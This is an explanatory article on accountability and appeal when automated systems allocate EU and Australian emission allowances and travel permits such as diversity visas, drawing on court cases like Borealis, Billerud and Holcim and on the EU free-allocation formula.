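# Automated allocation of emission allowances and travel permits: accountability and appeal

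## What is allocated, and which steps a machine can take

Governments limit some activities by requiring a permit for them. An emission allowance is a permit to emit a fixed amount of greenhouse gas, usually one tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. In an emissions trading system, a power station or steelworks must surrender one allowance for every tonne it emits, and it may buy allowances from other firms or sell those it does not need. A travel permit is any authorisation that a journey legally requires. The term covers visas, electronic travel authorisations, transit rights for lorries and the movement codes that Chinese cities used during the COVID-19 pandemic.

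Public authorities issue emission allowances and travel permits in large numbers, and they now leave part of the work to automated decision systems, which are software that makes an official decision or carries out a step towards one. Such a system may compute a steelworks' free allowances from a published formula, or sort visa applications by estimated risk. Some results will be wrong. Who is accountable for an error, and how much an appeal can correct, depends on which step the software performed, what kind of mistake occurred, and whether the authority had a fixed total to share out.

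A cap is the fixed total of allowances or permits that an authority may give out in a period. Emissions trading systems normally have one. The International Carbon Action Partnership (ICAP, 2026) counts 41 emissions trading systems in force, covering 26% of global greenhouse gas emissions. ICAP distinguishes absolute caps, which fix the number of tonnes, from the intensity-based caps that some systems use, which limit emissions per unit of output and so let the total rise with production.

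Most travel permits have no cap. An officer or a program checks whether the applicant meets the conditions, and earlier approvals don't weaken a later applicant's claim. ETIAS, the European Union's planned travel authorisation, will screen visitors this way. But the law caps the number of some travel permits. The United States gives out 50,000 diversity visas a year, in random order, to people from countries that have historically sent it few immigrants. Almost 15 million petitions arrived for the 2012 lottery, according to *Smirnov v. Clinton* (D.C. Circuit, 2012), a federal appeals court judgment on what went wrong with that year's draw.

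### Fixed rules, learned criteria and the official's part

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian agencies, uses the term "automated system" for software ranging from programs that calculate a payment from a formula in legislation to machine-learning tools that make predictions. The simpler programs are fixed-rule systems, in which people write the criteria in advance and the same inputs always give the same result. Williams, in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making*, notes that even a decision tree drawn by hand on paper counts as an algorithm in this sense, and that the programmers of a rules-based system control every "if–then" rule in it.

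A learned system derives its criteria from data or from trial and error, so nobody writes them out. Sales (2025), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, points out in the lecture *AI and Public Law* that even the programmers may be unable to foresee the results. A firm that disputes a formula can redo the calculation and show where the result diverges, but a traveller given a poor risk score by a learned system may be unable to do this, because such systems do not usually state how much each variable contributed to the result.

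The software's role in the decision also varies. Under full automation, it makes the decision without an official considering the individual case. Under decision support, it recommends an outcome, summarises a file or fetches facts, and an official decides. This distinction is hard to maintain in practice, because an official who accepts every recommendation adds little more than a signature. Sales suggests that the use of such software could be lawful where the official exercises meaningful oversight, has the authority and competence to change the outcome, and has considered all the relevant data. The classification matters because some legal rights to human review cover only decisions that software makes alone.

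### The steps of an allocation

Every allocation mixes arithmetic and discretion. The Commonwealth Ombudsman says discretion exists where the law gives an official a range of options, or a broad standard to apply, such as whether someone is a "fit and proper person". The facts alone do not settle such a decision, because the official must also choose how much weight to give each one. In 2004, Australia's Administrative Review Council took the view that systems that make decisions are generally suitable only for the non-discretionary parts. The Ombudsman repeats this view and adds that the courts have given no definitive guidance. Agencies should therefore get independent legal advice before they automate a discretion.

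If a scheme has a total, setting it is the first step. Software can forecast emissions or simulate prices for each possible cap, and a machine-learning system could in principle choose the total. But how much pollution to permit or how many immigrants to admit is a political choice. The Administrative Review Council's guidelines, *What decisions should be subject to merit review?* (1999), treat a similar choice, how much money a government gives to a whole programme, as a policy matter for which a minister answers to Parliament. People who object to such a decision can respond by voting, but they cannot appeal it.

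Choosing the rule also involves wide discretion. An authority could share allowances in proportion to past emissions, or by output multiplied by a benchmark; it could give visas to the first in the queue or draw lots. With a fixed-rule system, people make that choice and the software carries it out. A learned system automates part of the choice, since it derives the criteria from the data. This is easy to overlook when the authority describes the system as a tool for applying its policy. The Administrative Review Council regards rules that apply to the community at large as similar to legislation and so unsuitable for individual review. That reasoning depends on somebody having published the rule and a legislature being able to scrutinise it, which is doubtful when the rule is a model's fitted weights.

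An automated system can collect records, such as a factory's reported output, a roadside reader's log of a lorry or a conviction from a police database, without an official reading them. This step still involves some judgement, though it looks clerical, because someone has to choose which register to trust and how to word the form. The Commonwealth Ombudsman warns that narrow questions or fields can lead to a decision based on insufficient information without anyone realising that something is missing. Where the data come from a third party, the Ombudsman wants agencies to consider giving people a chance to dispute them.

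The software then calculates or scores. Multiplying a claim by a factor involves no discretion, but a score for how likely a visitor is to overstay replaces an evaluative judgement, however exact it looks. Sales doubts that present AI is well suited to decisions such as whether a person is "of good character" or a danger to the community.

Issuing an allowance or permit is usually mechanical. A registry credits an account, or a server sends an approval. If the law requires the authority to issue once certain conditions are met, the Administrative Review Council considers that there is nothing to review unless the parties disagree about whether the conditions were met. In that case, the review covers only the facts.

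The last step, correcting and sanctioning, involves both routine actions and judgment. A program can recompute an allocation, take back surplus units, charge a set penalty for each missing allowance or block a traveller's code. A person must weigh the circumstances to decide whether to reopen a closed year, excuse a late report or cancel a permit when its holder is already travelling. Because both kinds of work belong to the same step, an authority that automates the routine actions may unintentionally automate the judgments too.

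### Six kinds of error

In the simplest failure, the rule is lawful and the code is correct, but the register contains wrong data, such as last year's output or a conviction belonging to someone with the same name. Correcting the record and rerunning the calculation normally fixes this.

Even when the data are accurate and the software works as designed, a decision can rest on a criterion that the law does not allow. For example, a ministry might tell its programmers to make the system refuse every applicant under 25 when the statute calls for individual assessment. Correcting an applicant's file would not help, and every refusal under the rule would be suspect. This is why the Commonwealth Ombudsman wants each rule in a system to have a basis in legislation, with a reference to the exact section so that others can check it.

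When code is faulty, the written rule is lawful but the program does not follow it, as happened in the 2012 diversity visa lottery. The regulations required a computer to number petitions as they arrived and then rank them at random, and the State Department took its winners from the top of the random list. A new program skipped the random ranking and selected petitions in the order in which they were stored. Of the winning petitions, 98% dated from 5 or 6 October 2010, the first two days of a thirty-day window. The other 2% were later petitions that the database had used to fill gaps left when earlier ones came in too fast. The Department posted the results on 1 May 2011, shut the site four days later after complaints about the dates, and then annulled the draw, by which time about 22,000 winners had seen their names.

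No one reading the regulation would have objected to it. As the Commonwealth Ombudsman says, disclosing the rules does not show that the code implements them, and the practical check is to run test cases with the people who wrote the policy. In the lottery, the winners and losers tested the code only after the event.

A learned system can make a wrong prediction even when the data, rule and code are all correct, because its predictions are estimates. Williams illustrates how to measure these errors with a system that must pick out 14 suns from a set that also contains 9 lightning bolts. It picks seven shapes, of which four are suns. It therefore finds 4 of 14 suns (its sensitivity), correctly rejects 6 of 9 bolts (its specificity), is right in 4 of its 7 picks (its precision) and classifies 10 of 23 shapes correctly overall (its accuracy). If the suns are travellers who would break their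 visa conditions, the system has missed ten of them and flagged three people who would have complied. Williams argues that which figure matters most depends on which mistake is more serious. Only the three wrongly flagged travellers have reason to complain, so appeals will not reveal the ten the system missed.

Deliberate manipulation can happen even when the system has no defect. A firm may inflate its reported output, or an official with access may mark a person as barred for a reason the law does not recognise. Reviewing the rule and the code would not reveal this, so detection depends on a record of who changed what, which users must not be able to alter. Finally, a system outage produces no decision. A firm waiting for its allowances may face a delay, but a traveller at a gate is in effect refused. The Ombudsman's remedy is a trained officer who can make the decision by hand and explain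 it.

Software spreads several of these errors much faster than a careless clerk could. Sales observes that one mistake in an algorithm may affect many people before any claimant wins, and that courts would then have to decide what to do about all the earlier cases. He doesn't settle the question, but suggests that judges may have to devise orders that give an authority time to repair a system that mostly works.

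### Who answers, and what a review can change

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For example, a minister is accountable when she has to explain a botched allocation to a parliamentary committee that can censure her. The program that made the mistake can't be accountable because it can't face consequences, so an identifiable person or body has to be the actor.

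Liability is narrower than accountability and means a legal duty to remedy the harm. An agency is liable if a court can order it to pay a haulier for the trade lost to a wrongful block. An agency can be held accountable without being held liable. After the failed lottery, an official explained the fault in sworn declarations and the Department's inspector general criticised its testing, but the people who had briefly won received nothing.

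In merits review, a reviewer decides the case afresh and may replace the original decision. The Administrative Review Council describes the reviewer as taking the first decision-maker's place and reconsidering the facts, law and policy. For example, a tribunal might find that a conviction held against a visa applicant belonged to someone else with the same name, and grant the visa itself. The Australian judge Kerr stresses this power to settle the matter. He estimates that hundreds of thousands of Australians, perhaps millions, seek some form of merits review each year, compared with thousands or tens of thousands who go to court for judicial review.

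In judicial review, a court examines only whether the decision was lawful. It typically asks whether the procedure was fair, whether the authority stayed within its powers and whether a reasonable authority could have reached the outcome. If the court finds that the officer never considered the applicant's evidence, it will set the refusal aside and send the case back, but the same authority may refuse again on better grounds. Contestation covers any way an affected person can dispute the data, the rule or the result, including both forms of review and simpler steps such as asking a database operator by letter to delete an outdated entry.

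### Correcting one error under a cap

A tribunal that can replace an allocation decision still has to find the units for any increase it orders. Suppose ten firms each claim 13 units under a cap of 100. The claims total 130, so the authority multiplies each by 100/130, or about 0.769, and every firm receives 10. The EU uses a correction factor of this kind for its free carbon allowances. Under this method, a firm's share is the cap times its own claim, divided by the sum of all claims, so each firm's result depends on every firm's data.

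Suppose that one firm's true claim was 26 and a clerk recorded half of it. The total should have been 143 and the factor 0.699, which would have given that firm 18.2 units and the others 9.1 each. Correcting the error would give the firm 8.2 more units, all taken from the other nine firms, which did nothing wrong.

| Situation | Sum of claims | Factor | Misrecorded firm | Each other firm | Reserve |
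|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First calculation | 130 | 0.769 | 10 | 10 | none |
| Corrected | 143 | 0.699 | 18.2 | 9.1 | none |
| First calculation, 10 units held back | 130 | 0.692 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Corrected from the reserve | 143 | 0.692 | 18 | 9 | 1 |

A reserve lets the authority correct the error without reopening nine other accounts, but each of the ten firms starts with 9 units instead of 10. By the same arithmetic, firms have an interest in their rivals' figures. If the firm's true claim had been 13 and it had reported 26, the second row would show how much one false return harms nine honest competitors.

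By contrast, if there is no cap on travel authorisations, granting one that was wrongly refused does not deprive anyone else of one or change the next applicant's chances.

The Administrative Review Council concluded from this difference that merits review is generally inappropriate where an authority divides a finite resource and a successful appeal would disturb an allocation already made to somebody else. Both conditions must hold, so a budget with some flexibility does not qualify. In such cases, the Council asked for fair processes, clear criteria and objective decisions to compensate for the lack of appeal. It took a different view of decisions on who may enter the country, holding that national sovereignty alone was no reason to exclude them from review.

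The Council's argument has less force for emission allowances than for research grants, one of its own examples, because allowances can be finely divided. With 10,000 firms and a cap of 100,000 units, correcting the same clerical error would take about a thousandth of a unit from each of the other firms. The main obstacle would be the administrative work of adjusting 9,999 accounts, some belonging to firms that have already sold their units.

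Visas cannot be divided between competing claimants, and this worked against the lottery winners of May 2011. They sued to have the first draw honoured, but the district court dismissed the case, and a day later the State Department published the results of a second draw in which most of them had lost. On appeal, the D.C. Circuit acknowledged their "frustration and heartbreak" but refused to restore their places. Any visa numbers returned to them would have come from the winners of the second draw, and the judges thought the unfairness to those people would be at least as serious.

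## Free carbon allowances in the EU: allocation by published formula

The EU emissions trading system covers power stations, heavy industry and parts of transport. Since 2013 firms have normally had to buy their allowances at auction or from each other, but many industrial plants still receive some free. López Hernández explains why in *Free allocation in the EU emissions trading system*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament. A manufacturer that must pay for its emissions might move production to a country with weaker rules, which could increase global emissions. Officials call this carbon leakage.

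Free allowances are worth money, so EU legislation fixes each plant's share through a formula that anyone can read:

free allowances = benchmark × historical activity level × carbon-leakage factor × border-levy factor × correction factor

### How the formula works

The benchmark is a number of allowances per unit of output, usually a tonne of product. Plants that make the same product have the same benchmark, so a cleaner plant can cover a larger share of its emissions with free allowances than a dirtier competitor. The EU has 52 product benchmarks, plus two "fallback" benchmarks, one for heat and one for fuel, for processes that fit none of the product categories.

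*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1412* (2026) sets the benchmark values for 2026–2030. For grey cement clinker, the material ground into cement, the benchmark started at 0.766 allowances per tonne, based on plants' performance in 2007 and 2008. In 2021 and 2022, the most efficient 10% of plants emitted an average of 0.689 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of clinker. This was 10.05% below the starting benchmark, an improvement of about 0.72% a year over 14 years. The Commission applied this rate over 20 years, which cut the starting benchmark by 14.4% to 0.656. Even an average plant in the top 10% will therefore receive too few free allowances to cover its emissions unless it has improved since 2022.

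The historical activity level is the plant's average annual output during a baseline period, 2019 to 2023 for the current allocation. The carbon-leakage factor is 100% for sectors the Commission has listed as at high risk of leakage. For most other sectors it is 30% until 2026 and then falls to zero by 2030. The Commission can also list a single product when the wider sector does not qualify, as it has done for concentrated tomato puree.

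The border-levy factor applies only to goods covered by the carbon border adjustment mechanism, which makes importers pay a carbon price similar to the one EU producers face. These goods include cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers and hydrogen. Since the levy is meant to replace free allocation, the factor falls from 97.5% in 2026 to 51.5% in 2030, and free allocation for these goods ends in 2034.

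Finally, the cross-sectoral correction factor keeps total free allocation within a legal ceiling. The law reserves 57% of all allowances for auction, although industry can receive a further 3% if needed to avoid a cut. If the plants' combined claims are still too high, the Commission reduces them by a uniform percentage, as in the example of the ten firms above, but the most efficient 10% of plants under each benchmark are now exempt. From 2021 to 2025 the factor was 100%, so no plant's allocation was cut.

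For example, a cement works that produced an average of 1,000,000 tonnes of clinker a year in the baseline period would start with 656,000 allowances (1,000,000 × 0.656). Cement is on the leakage list, so only the border-levy factor reduces this figure. The table assumes a correction factor of 100% and annual emissions of 700,000 tonnes.

| Year | Border-levy factor | Free allowances | Allowances the works must buy |
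|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 97.5% | 639,600 | 60,400 |
| 2027 | 95% | 623,200 | 76,800 |
| 2028 | 90% | 590,400 | 109,600 |
| 2029 | 77.5% | 508,400 | 191,600 |
| 2030 | 51.5% | 337,840 | 362,160 |

If the Commission set a correction factor of 90%, the works would lose another 63,960 allowances in 2026. The operator can check the whole calculation with simple arithmetic, except for the correction factor, which depends on other plants' data.

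### Who supplies the data and who checks them

The operator first divides its plant into sub-installations, each covered by one benchmark, and reports the output and emissions of each. An independent verifier then checks the report. New plants go through a similar process. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/331* (2018), a new entrant reports data for the first calendar year after it starts normal operation, and the member state determines its allocation.

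The national authority calculates a preliminary allocation for each existing plant and sends the list to the Commission. The Commission reviews the lists and sets the benchmark values and, if necessary, the correction factor. The national authority then adopts the final allocation, and the registry, an electronic system of accounts, credits the allowances. The operator therefore knows which authority to sue, and the law does not need a clause like Australia's that attributes a computer's output to an official.

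The Commission's review involves a good deal of human judgement. Member states had to submit their lists for 2026–2030 by 30 September 2024, using a standard electronic template. According to *Commission Decision (EU) 2026/1312* (2026), officials first checked for missing information and requested it. They then compared each plant's data with the allocation rules and with data from other plants in the same sector. They examined whether the plant was eligible, whether the operator had drawn the boundaries between sub-installations correctly, and which emissions belonged to each sub-installation. They used a risk assessment, based partly on emissions intensity, to select plants for closer study.

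Software can flag a plant whose figures differ from its competitors', but deciding where one production process ends and another begins requires knowledge of the plant. The Commission finished its review in June 2026, more than 20 months after the deadline and nearly halfway through the first year of the allocation period. It rejected only two plants, one in Spain and one in Sweden, because more than 95% of their emissions came from burning biomass, which excluded them from the trading system.

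The registry relies more heavily on software. The Court of Justice of the European Union set out the rules on registry checks in *Holcim (Romania) SA v European Commission* (2016), a judgment about stolen allowances. A central administrator must run an automated check on every issue, transfer and cancellation of allowances. If the check finds an irregularity, the administrator informs the member state concerned, which must not register the transaction until someone has resolved the problem.

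A sub-installation's allocation also changes, under a fixed rule, if its average output over two years differs from its historical activity level by more than 15%. Suppose the cement works produced an average of 860,000 tonnes of clinker in 2025 and 2026, a drop of 14%. It would keep all 623,200 of its free allowances for 2027. If it averaged 840,000 tonnes, a drop of 16%, it would receive only 523,488, losing almost 100,000 allowances over a difference of 20,000 tonnes. Officials have no discretion over the threshold, so a program can apply the rule, but a plant close to the threshold has a strong reason to dispute or manipulate its output figures.

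Other adjustments are harder to automate. An operator can lose 20% of its allocation if it has ignored the recommendations of an energy audit. The same penalty applies to plants with especially high emissions for their benchmark, unless they have an approved climate neutrality plan. Someone has to decide whether the operator carried out the recommended measures and whether the plan is good enough.

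### Borealis: a correction factor based on inconsistent data

The Commission got the shared correction factor wrong in 2013, as the Court of Justice of the European Union found in *Borealis Polyolefine GmbH v Bundesminister für Land- und Forstwirtschaft, Umwelt und Wasserwirtschaft* (2016).

To set the factor for 2013–2020, the Commission compared the plants' combined claims with the ceiling on free allocation to industry. For the 2013 ceiling, it took 34.78% of the EU-wide quantity of 1,976,784,044 allowances, matching industry's share of past emissions, which gave about 687.6 million. It then added 121.7 million for emissions that entered the trading system in 2013, when the system expanded to include aluminium production and more of the chemical industry. The ceiling came to 809.3 million. Claims were higher, so the Commission set the factor at 94.27%.

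The 121.7 million was wrong because member states had not all counted the same thing. The French text of the directive refers to emissions that entered the system in 2013, while the English, German, Dutch and several other texts refer to emissions from *installations* that entered in 2013. If a chemical works had its boilers in the system from 2005 and its process emissions added in 2013, the process emissions would raise the ceiling under the French wording but not under the English, which excludes them because the works was already in the system. The Commission combined the member states' figures even though, according to the Italian court that raised this point, the Netherlands had reported only emissions from new installations, while Belgium and France had also included new activities at old ones.

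Firms in Austria, Italy and the Netherlands, including Borealis, OMV, Dow and Eni, challenged their allocations in national courts, seeking a higher ceiling. They argued that all newly covered emissions should count towards it, whether or not the installation was new, and the member states' inconsistent figures supported their argument. Some also wanted the ceiling to include emissions from generating electricity from waste gases and from producing heat in combined heat and power plants.

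The Court rejected the argument about electricity and heat because the directive excluded electricity generators from the ceiling and gave the Commission no discretion to include them. It agreed that the data were inconsistent but adopted the narrower reading. The EU's overall cap had risen in 2013 to cover new installations, and the ceiling on free allocation was supposed to reflect that increase, so both calculations had to use the same data. On this reading, the Commission had counted too many emissions and set the ceiling too high. The factor was therefore unlawful, as the firms had argued, but the error had favoured them.

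This outcome was possible because the firms challenged a figure that applied to the whole system. A tribunal reviewing one plant's output data could have corrected that plant's allocation alone. The Court had to decide whether the common factor was lawful, so it could not limit itself to errors that had cost the claimants money. The environmental network CAN Europe summed up the result in its headline, *EU court rules companies received too many free allowances*. The Court was more cautious in its own press release, *The Court declares invalid the maximum annual amount of free allowances* (2016), noting that the new ceiling could be higher or lower depending on data still to come from member states.

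The Commission had argued that it had no power to change the figures that member states sent. The Court replied that the Commission should have made sure it received the right data, or at least asked for corrections. By this reasoning, a body that calculates results from many sources of data cannot escape responsibility for bad inputs merely because someone else supplied them.

The Court delayed the effect of its ruling by ten months and protected all measures that authorities had adopted, or would adopt during that time, on the basis of the old factor. If it had struck down the factor immediately, every final allocation based on it would have been open to challenge, although firms and authorities had relied on those allocations in good faith. There would also have been no factor for new allocations, and the trading system might have stalled. The Court made no exception for the firms that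 had brought the cases. An exception might have left them worse off, since the new ceiling could be lower.

*Commission Decision (EU) 2017/126* lowered the correction factor for free allowances. To calculate the new factor, the Commission used the same method as in 2013, starting with the figures that member states had originally submitted and asking for clarification where necessary. It removed emissions from new activities at installations that were already in the system before 2013, as well as installations that member states had voluntarily brought in before that date. It kept plants that had since closed or merged, because nobody could have foreseen those changes when the states collected the data. It also took account of mistakes in the national lists that authorities had corrected by the end of 2016.

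| Year | Factor set in 2013 | Factor set in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 94.27% | 89.21% |
| 2017 | 87.61% | 82.91% |
| 2020 | 82.44% | 78.01% |

If claims are held constant, the difference between the old and new factors amounts to roughly 43 million allowances for 2013. But the new factors applied only to decisions that created or changed an allocation from 1 March 2017. National authorities had already fixed allocations for the whole period up to 2020, so a plant whose allocation did not change kept the old, higher factor. With a preliminary claim of 100,000 allowances for 2020, that plant would receive 82,438, while a plant with the same claim under the new factor would receive 78,009.

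The firms that gained from the error thus kept most of that gain. The cost fell mainly on the public, because each extra free allowance was one fewer for governments to auction. It is hard to see what else the Court could have done without reopening thousands of accounts, but the case shows that a faulty parameter can stay in use for years. The Commission adopted the original factor in September 2013 and replaced it three and a half years later.

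The legal route contributed to the delay. The Dutch government argued that the firms should have challenged the Commission's decision directly at EU level. The Court disagreed. The factor applied to the firms as operators of installations and did not single them out, so it was not clear that a direct action would have been admissible. The firms had to sue their national authorities first and wait for the national courts to refer the question to the Court.

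The firms also lacked some of the data they needed to check the result, which limited the use of the published formula. The Dutch Council of State said that the Commission's decision did not contain all the figures behind the factor and that the claimants had been unable to obtain them. An Italian court also thought the Commission had given inadequate reasons. The Court of Justice never ruled on these complaints, because it had already found the factor invalid on other grounds. In a separate case brought by the glassmaker Saint-Gobain, it did annul the Commission's refusal to give full access to the list of plants that Germany had submitted, but only for certain installations.

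### Deadlines, penalties and stolen allowances

The German chemical company INEOS applied for its free allocation in January 2012, before the deadline, but left out data on its direct emissions in 2006 and 2007. According to the Climate Litigation Database's summary of *INEOS Köln GmbH v Republic of Germany*, the company had wrongly assumed that the German authority already had the figures. The authority refused to consider them because INEOS submitted them after the deadline. INEOS argued that the authority should have asked for the missing data, and sued in Berlin.

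In February 2018 the Court of Justice held that EU law allowed Germany to impose such a deadline, even if nobody discovered the omission until the deadline had passed. Under the principle of effectiveness, however, a deadline must not make it practically impossible or excessively difficult for firms to exercise their rights. *Opinion of Advocate General Saugmandsgaard Øe* (2017), the independent advice that the Court received before ruling, discusses this principle and the principle of equivalence, under which a state may not treat claims based on EU law less favourably than similar domestic ones.

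A deadline makes sense when each plant's allocation depends on the total of all claims. But the authorities had more room for late corrections than the INEOS case suggests, since the Commission included corrections from as late as 2016 when it recalculated the factor. An authority could also reduce the need for late corrections by programming its application form to reject submissions with two years of data missing.

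The rules are equally strict when firms surrender their allowances. Two Swedish paper companies in the Billerud group had enough allowances in their accounts to cover their emissions on the deadline, 30 April 2007, but failed to surrender them. They blamed an internal administrative breakdown. Sweden's environmental agency fined them €40 for each of the 53,261 tonnes involved, about €2.1 million.

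In *Billerud Karlsborg AB and Billerud Skärblacka AB v Naturvårdsverket* (2013), the Court of Justice upheld the penalty. It reasoned that the system depends on accurate accounts, so firms must surrender their allowances on time, and owning them is not enough. A firm can escape the fine only through force majeure, meaning unusual and unforeseeable circumstances beyond its control that it could not have avoided with all due care. The Court also held that judges cannot reduce the fine as disproportionate, because EU legislators had chosen a fixed amount so that every country would treat offenders alike and traders would have no incentive to manipulate the market by withholding allowances.

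The €40 rate applied only for the system's first three years, then rose to €100. At the higher rate, the same mistake would have cost the two companies €5.3 million. The Court later found the €100 rate proportionate too, in a case involving an insolvent German firm, according to a summary by InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law.

A program could easily apply this penalty, and it is the clearest example in the EU system of a sanction that leaves no room for leniency. The Court noted that member states may send warnings and reminders before the deadline, and some do. Because the rule is so rigid, an automatic reminder may protect a careless firm better than any right of appeal.

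On 16 November 2010 someone gained access to the cement producer Holcim's account in the Romanian registry and transferred 1.6 million allowances to accounts in Italy and Liechtenstein. The loss did not result from a decision by a public authority. Within hours the allowances had passed through several other countries, and buyers on exchanges in Paris and Amsterdam eventually acquired them, according to CemNet's *Holcim considers next move after court rejects carbon theft lawsuit*.

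Eight days after the theft, Holcim asked the Commission to have the allowances frozen. The Commission replied that it had no power to block individual allowances, that recovering them was a matter for national authorities, and that data on who held them were confidential for five years. It later added that stolen allowances were still valid and that whoever held them could use them to cover emissions. The EU's anti-fraud office sent 300 gigabytes of data to the Romanian prosecutor, but Holcim received nothing from the Commission.

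Holcim sued for compensation and lost. On appeal, the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that the registry rules allowed the Commission to suspend access to a whole registry if the system was under threat, but not to freeze particular allowances for the benefit of a victim. The duty to run automated checks gives the Commission no power to block allowances either. The Court also held that the confidentiality rules were lawful, since the police or prosecutors could pass the data on to a victim, who could then sue to recover the allowances.

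Authorities eventually returned about 695,000 allowances, which left more than 900,000 missing. Carbon Pulse's *Holcim launches appeal with EU's top court over 2010 EUA thefts* reported that the lower EU court had left the loss with Holcim and ordered it to pay the Commission's legal costs. The company had separately sued Romania's environment agency. The result was harsh for the victim of a hack, though the alternative would also have been harsh for an innocent buyer whose allowances became worthless. The weakness was the lack of a quick remedy. The thieves moved the allowances across Europe within hours, and nobody at the Commission had the power to stop a particular batch while the courts worked out who owned it.

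### Political choices in the 2026 benchmarks

A published formula makes it difficult for a minister to favour one factory over another, which is an advantage over case-by-case allocation. A cement producer can see from the regulation that its rivals have the same benchmark. However, the negotiations over the benchmarks for 2026–2030 suggest that politicians now argue over the terms of the formula instead of what each factory receives.

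The heat benchmark started at about 62.3 allowances per terajoule, and by 2021–2022 the most efficient 10% of plants were emitting only 7.2 tonnes per terajoule. If the European Commission had extended that trend to 20 years, as it did for clinker, the benchmark would have fallen below zero. But legislators had limited the reduction in any benchmark to 50% over the period, so the Commission set it at 31.2, a figure determined more by that limit than by any plant's performance.

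The heat and fuel benchmarks are both 34% lower than in 2021–2025, and several governments objected. Italy asked the Commission to freeze the old values. Spain wanted separate heat benchmarks for different temperature ranges, and its industry minister complained about a lack of transparency. In June 2026 the member states approved the new values by 17 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. At the same time, the Commission promised to propose more generous heat and fuel benchmarks.

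That proposal is now before the European Parliament and the Council, both of which must approve it. The European Parliament's summary, *EU Emissions Trading System*, puts the increase at around 80 million free allowances. The Commission normally calculates a benchmark from plants' performance and then adds up the claims. To arrive at this increase, it would instead start from the number of allowances still available below the ceiling and choose a limit on the benchmark cuts that uses all of those allowances without triggering the correction factor. The new values would apply from 2027, and the 2027 benchmarks would be raised further to compensate firms for 2026.

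The proposal also suggests that the correction factor for 2026–2030 should be 100%, although neither of the Commission's two acts of June 2026 sets one. If there is room for another 80 million free allowances without a cut, claims under the current benchmarks must be below the ceiling. Using up the whole margin would leave other sectors with less protection if total claims turned out higher than estimated.

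Accounting rules can be just as political. For some products, the Commission's new benchmarks include emissions from the electricity that plants use. López Hernández reports that this is expected to increase free allocation by around €4 billion. The hot metal benchmark covers steel made by direct reduction, a cleaner method than the conventional blast furnace, but the law excludes this steel from the calculation of the benchmark's value. This prevents the cleaner plants from lowering the allocation of the blast furnaces they compete with.

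All these choices are public and apply to whole industries. Business groups can lobby for more free allowances, while organisations such as Sandbag and Carbon Market Watch argue that there are already too many. The operator of an individual plant can challenge the data or the calculation in a national court, as the Borealis claimants did, but would struggle to challenge a limit that the legislators chose. In Billerud, the Court of Justice of the European Union said it would overturn such a choice only if it was manifestly incorrect or if the harm to some firms was wholly disproportionate to the benefits.

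## Australia's emissions registry: a statute that lets a computer program decide

In the EU, a national authority adopts each plant's free allocation, so a firm with a complaint knows whom to sue. If a program decides and no official considers the case, it may be unclear who made the decision, or whether it legally counts as a decision. Australian statutes address this with attribution clauses, which treat a computer's output as the decision of a named official or body. One such clause covers the country's electronic register of emissions units.

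The Clean Energy Regulator, a government agency, keeps this register. According to its guide for account holders, *Unit and Certificate Registry*, accounts hold two main kinds of unit. Australian carbon credit units come from projects that store carbon or avoid emissions, such as tree planting. Safeguard mechanism credit units go to large industrial facilities that emit less than their legal limit. A facility that exceeds its limit can surrender either kind to make up the difference, so a unit works much like an allowance. But the register does not divide a fixed total among account holders, and correcting one entry does not affect most other accounts.

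### A broad power that appears unused

Section 87 of the *Australian National Registry of Emissions Units Act 2011* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024, compilation dated 14 October 2024) lets the regulator arrange, by legislative instrument, for computer programs under its control to make any decision, exercise any power or meet any obligation that the regulator has under the Act or its regulations. Anything a program does under such an arrangement legally counts as the regulator's own act.

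A legislative instrument is a rule that an official makes under powers granted by Parliament. It goes on a public register, and either house can usually strike it down, so the agency could not hand decisions to a program unnoticed. Once in force, though, the arrangement could cover matters of judgement as well as clerical work. For example, the regulator may suspend an account if it is satisfied that this is prudent to protect the register from abuse or crime. Section 87 is broad enough to let a program order the suspension, but it is unclear whether the regulator would then be "satisfied" in the legal sense.

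The power appears to be unused. The Federal Register of Legislation lists rules made under section 94A and regulations made under section 97, but nothing under section 87. That does not rule out an instrument that the regulator made and later repealed.

Software nevertheless runs the register. The Clean Energy Regulator moved it to a new blockchain platform, along with more than 177 million active and cancelled carbon credits and the history of over 2,000 accounts. Account holders transfer units online, but the agency has gone back to manual transfers for one older kind of unit, an international credit from the Kyoto Protocol era. Since June 2026, holders of these credits have had to request transfers on a form, and staff carry them out.

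In its published statement on artificial intelligence (reproduced in ANU Cybernetics' *Clean Energy Regulator*, 2025), the regulator promises that staff make all decisions affecting people, organisations or eligibility. But it defines AI as a system that infers how to produce its outputs, which excludes an ordinary program that moves units between accounts under fixed rules.

Without an instrument, section 87 does not turn the software's actions into the regulator's decisions. This probably matters little when the software carries out an owner's valid instruction, since a court could treat the software as the regulator's tool, like a calculator. The legal basis would be weaker if a program suspended accounts on its own. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), which drafts the government's bills, considers that any system that makes an administrative decision under legislation needs express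 legislative authority.

### One wrong entry

Suppose a steelworks buys 10,000 carbon credits from a forestry company, and a software fault puts them in a cement producer's account. Nobody has made a decision against the steelworks, but it can force one by applying in writing for a correction.

The *Australian National Registry of Emissions Units Act 2011* (2011), as it stood before Parliament added safeguard credits in 2023, sets out the correction process. Under section 19, the regulator may correct a clerical error, an obvious defect, an entry made "without sufficient cause", or an entry that wrongly exists or was wrongly removed. It can also act on its own initiative, and it must publish the details of any change. Section 20 adds a wider power to alter the register, but only to keep it in line with the Kyoto Protocol's rules, so it would not help the steelworks.

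The regulator can stop the cement producer from selling the credits while it considers the application. It may delay a transfer for up to five business days, refuse it, or restrict or suspend the account, all without warning. The European Commission had no comparable power over individual allowances when thieves emptied Holcim's account. An account holder who objects to a refusal, restriction or suspension can ask the regulator to reverse it, and the regulator must take all reasonable steps to answer within seven days. If the credits have already gone to an innocent buyer, a correction may come too late, because the Act's correction powers are subject to rules on who owns a unit.

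If the regulator refuses to correct the entry, the steelworks can appeal the refusal. Section 82 lists 13 kinds of reviewable decision, including refusing to open an account, closing one, refusing to alter the register, and continuing to block a transfer. It also lists decisions to alter the register, so the cement producer could appeal if the steelworks won.

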